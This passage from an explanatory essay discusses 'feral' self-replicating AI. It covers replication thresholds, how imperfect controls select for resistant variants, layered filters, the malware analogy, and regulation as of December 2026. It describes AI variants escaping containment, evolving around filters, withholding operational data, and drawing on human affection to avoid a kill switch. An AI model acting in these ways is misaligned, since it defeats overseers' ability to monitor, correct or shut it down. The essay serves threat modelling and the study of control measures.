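Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but none includes a number. A natural quantity to limit is R, the average number of working successors that a copy leaves under realistic conditions. A lineage with R below 1 eventually dies out, but one escaped copy would first produce a lineage averaging 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself. That is two copies if R is 0.5, ten if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. Each extra copy could change in a way that raises R above 1, so a safe limit would have to be well below 1.

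### How imperfect control selects for resistance

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a variant escape it. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria and pesticides favour resistant pests in the same way.

Suppose a filter removes 99% of ordinary variants but only 50% of resistant ones, and the population starts with 999,000 ordinary variants and 1,000 resistant ones. After one pass, 9,990 ordinary and 500 resistant variants remain, so about 5% of the survivors are resistant. After a second pass, about 100 ordinary and 250 resistant variants remain, so the resistant share is 71%.

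The last column of the table shows what happens if the survivors multiply tenfold after each pass.

| Passes | Resistant share | Survivors without copying | Population with tenfold copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 10,490 | 104,900 |
| 2 | 71.4% | 350 | 34,990 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 126 | 126,000 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 63 | 625,100 |
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 31 | 3,125,000 |

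The filter never changes, but it removes 99% of the population on the first pass, 97% on the second and only 64% on the third. With copying, the population falls by more than 96% in two rounds, which would look like success, but then grows to three times its original size by the fifth round.

The filter still removes half of the resistant variants at each pass, so their number grows only if the survivors more than double before the next pass. If they copied themselves more slowly than that, the filter would eventually eliminate both resistant and non-resistant variants. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated, and that campaign succeeded without vaccinating everyone. Control therefore does not have to be "absolute and complete", but it must keep R below 1 for every variant that is likely to arise.

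Using two controls with different weaknesses makes it easier to stop resistant variants from spreading. Suppose a second filter removes 99% of variants, including those that resist the first. Only 0.5% of variants that resist just the first filter would then survive both, so their numbers would fall even if each survivor made ten copies. Doctors combine drugs against tuberculosis and HIV for the same reason. If resistance to each filter occurs independently in one variant in 1,000, one in a million resists both. A population of a million would contain one such variant on average, so combined controls work best while the population is still small.

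Eiben and colleagues expected robots to evolve ways around controls too. They thought robots were very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but more likely to stop sharing data about their operation. They suggested a mandatory recorder, like an aircraft's black box. Robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds would be harder to control. People who grew fond of them might give them extra energy or hesitate to use the kill switch, and the appealing features would spread. Some people might also come to see the robots as a form of life and object to the switch on moral grounds.

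### How far the comparison with malware holds

Boudry accepts the argument about resistance and thinks feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate. But he doubts that this would lead to disaster, because decades of computer viruses have not. Virus writers may gain a temporary advantage with a new virus, and some viruses alter their own code, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. Boudry expects people to defend against feral AI in a similar way, by using well-behaved AI to hunt it.

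Much of the defence against malware would also work against feral AI, which would likewise run on machines whose owners want it removed. Owners can disconnect a machine, erase it and restore it from a backup, and one security update can protect millions of others. A large language model would be much harder to move unnoticed than a virus, which may be only a few kilobytes long.

The comparison with malware is weaker on evolution. Ray wrote in 1991 that computer viruses and worms can replicate but "fortunately" cannot evolve. Viruses that alter their own code mostly change how they look to antivirus software, while new abilities have come from human authors. The history of malware therefore shows that defenders can keep up with people who write hostile programs, but not whether they could keep up with a population that improves without an author. A feral system that included a language model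 might rewrite its behavior as well as its appearance.

Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten human existence only if one system improved so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible. He mentions a counterexample from biology, in which early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. But he argues that those animals were no match for humans in intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This is reassuring only if domesticated AI stays capable and reliable, which is disputed.

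A contest can also do great harm without ending in catastrophe. Boudry compares the arms race he expects to the one between antibiotics and bacteria, which neither side has won. By a widely used estimate, resistant bacterial infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

### Measures in place by December 2026

As of December 2026, no country appears to have required an evolvability assessment, lineage records for AI variants or human approval of AI replication. Rana and Singh observe that many existing frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, focus on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They consider these necessary but insufficient for identifying when a system has become a population of lasting, modifiable agents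 under selection. The AI Act's preamble mentions the risk of models copying themselves, but a preamble imposes no duties, and the American framework is voluntary.

Some researchers had adopted individual measures on their own initiative. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox under human oversight, kept its changes traceable, and did not let agents alter the process that chose parents. They left open the possibility of lifting that last restriction in future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. This loosens human control over variation but does not give the agents a way out of a sandbox.

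Not everyone supports strict controls. *Instrumental succession*, an August 2026 paper, favours self-improving AI with humans in the loop but opposes unnecessary technical blocks on AI capabilities. It recommends studying how and when to move people out of specific oversight roles while keeping meaningful oversight of the whole system. This position is hard to reconcile with requiring central approval for every replication. Both sides of the dispute over evolvable AI include supporters of a narrower ban on self-replicating agents.
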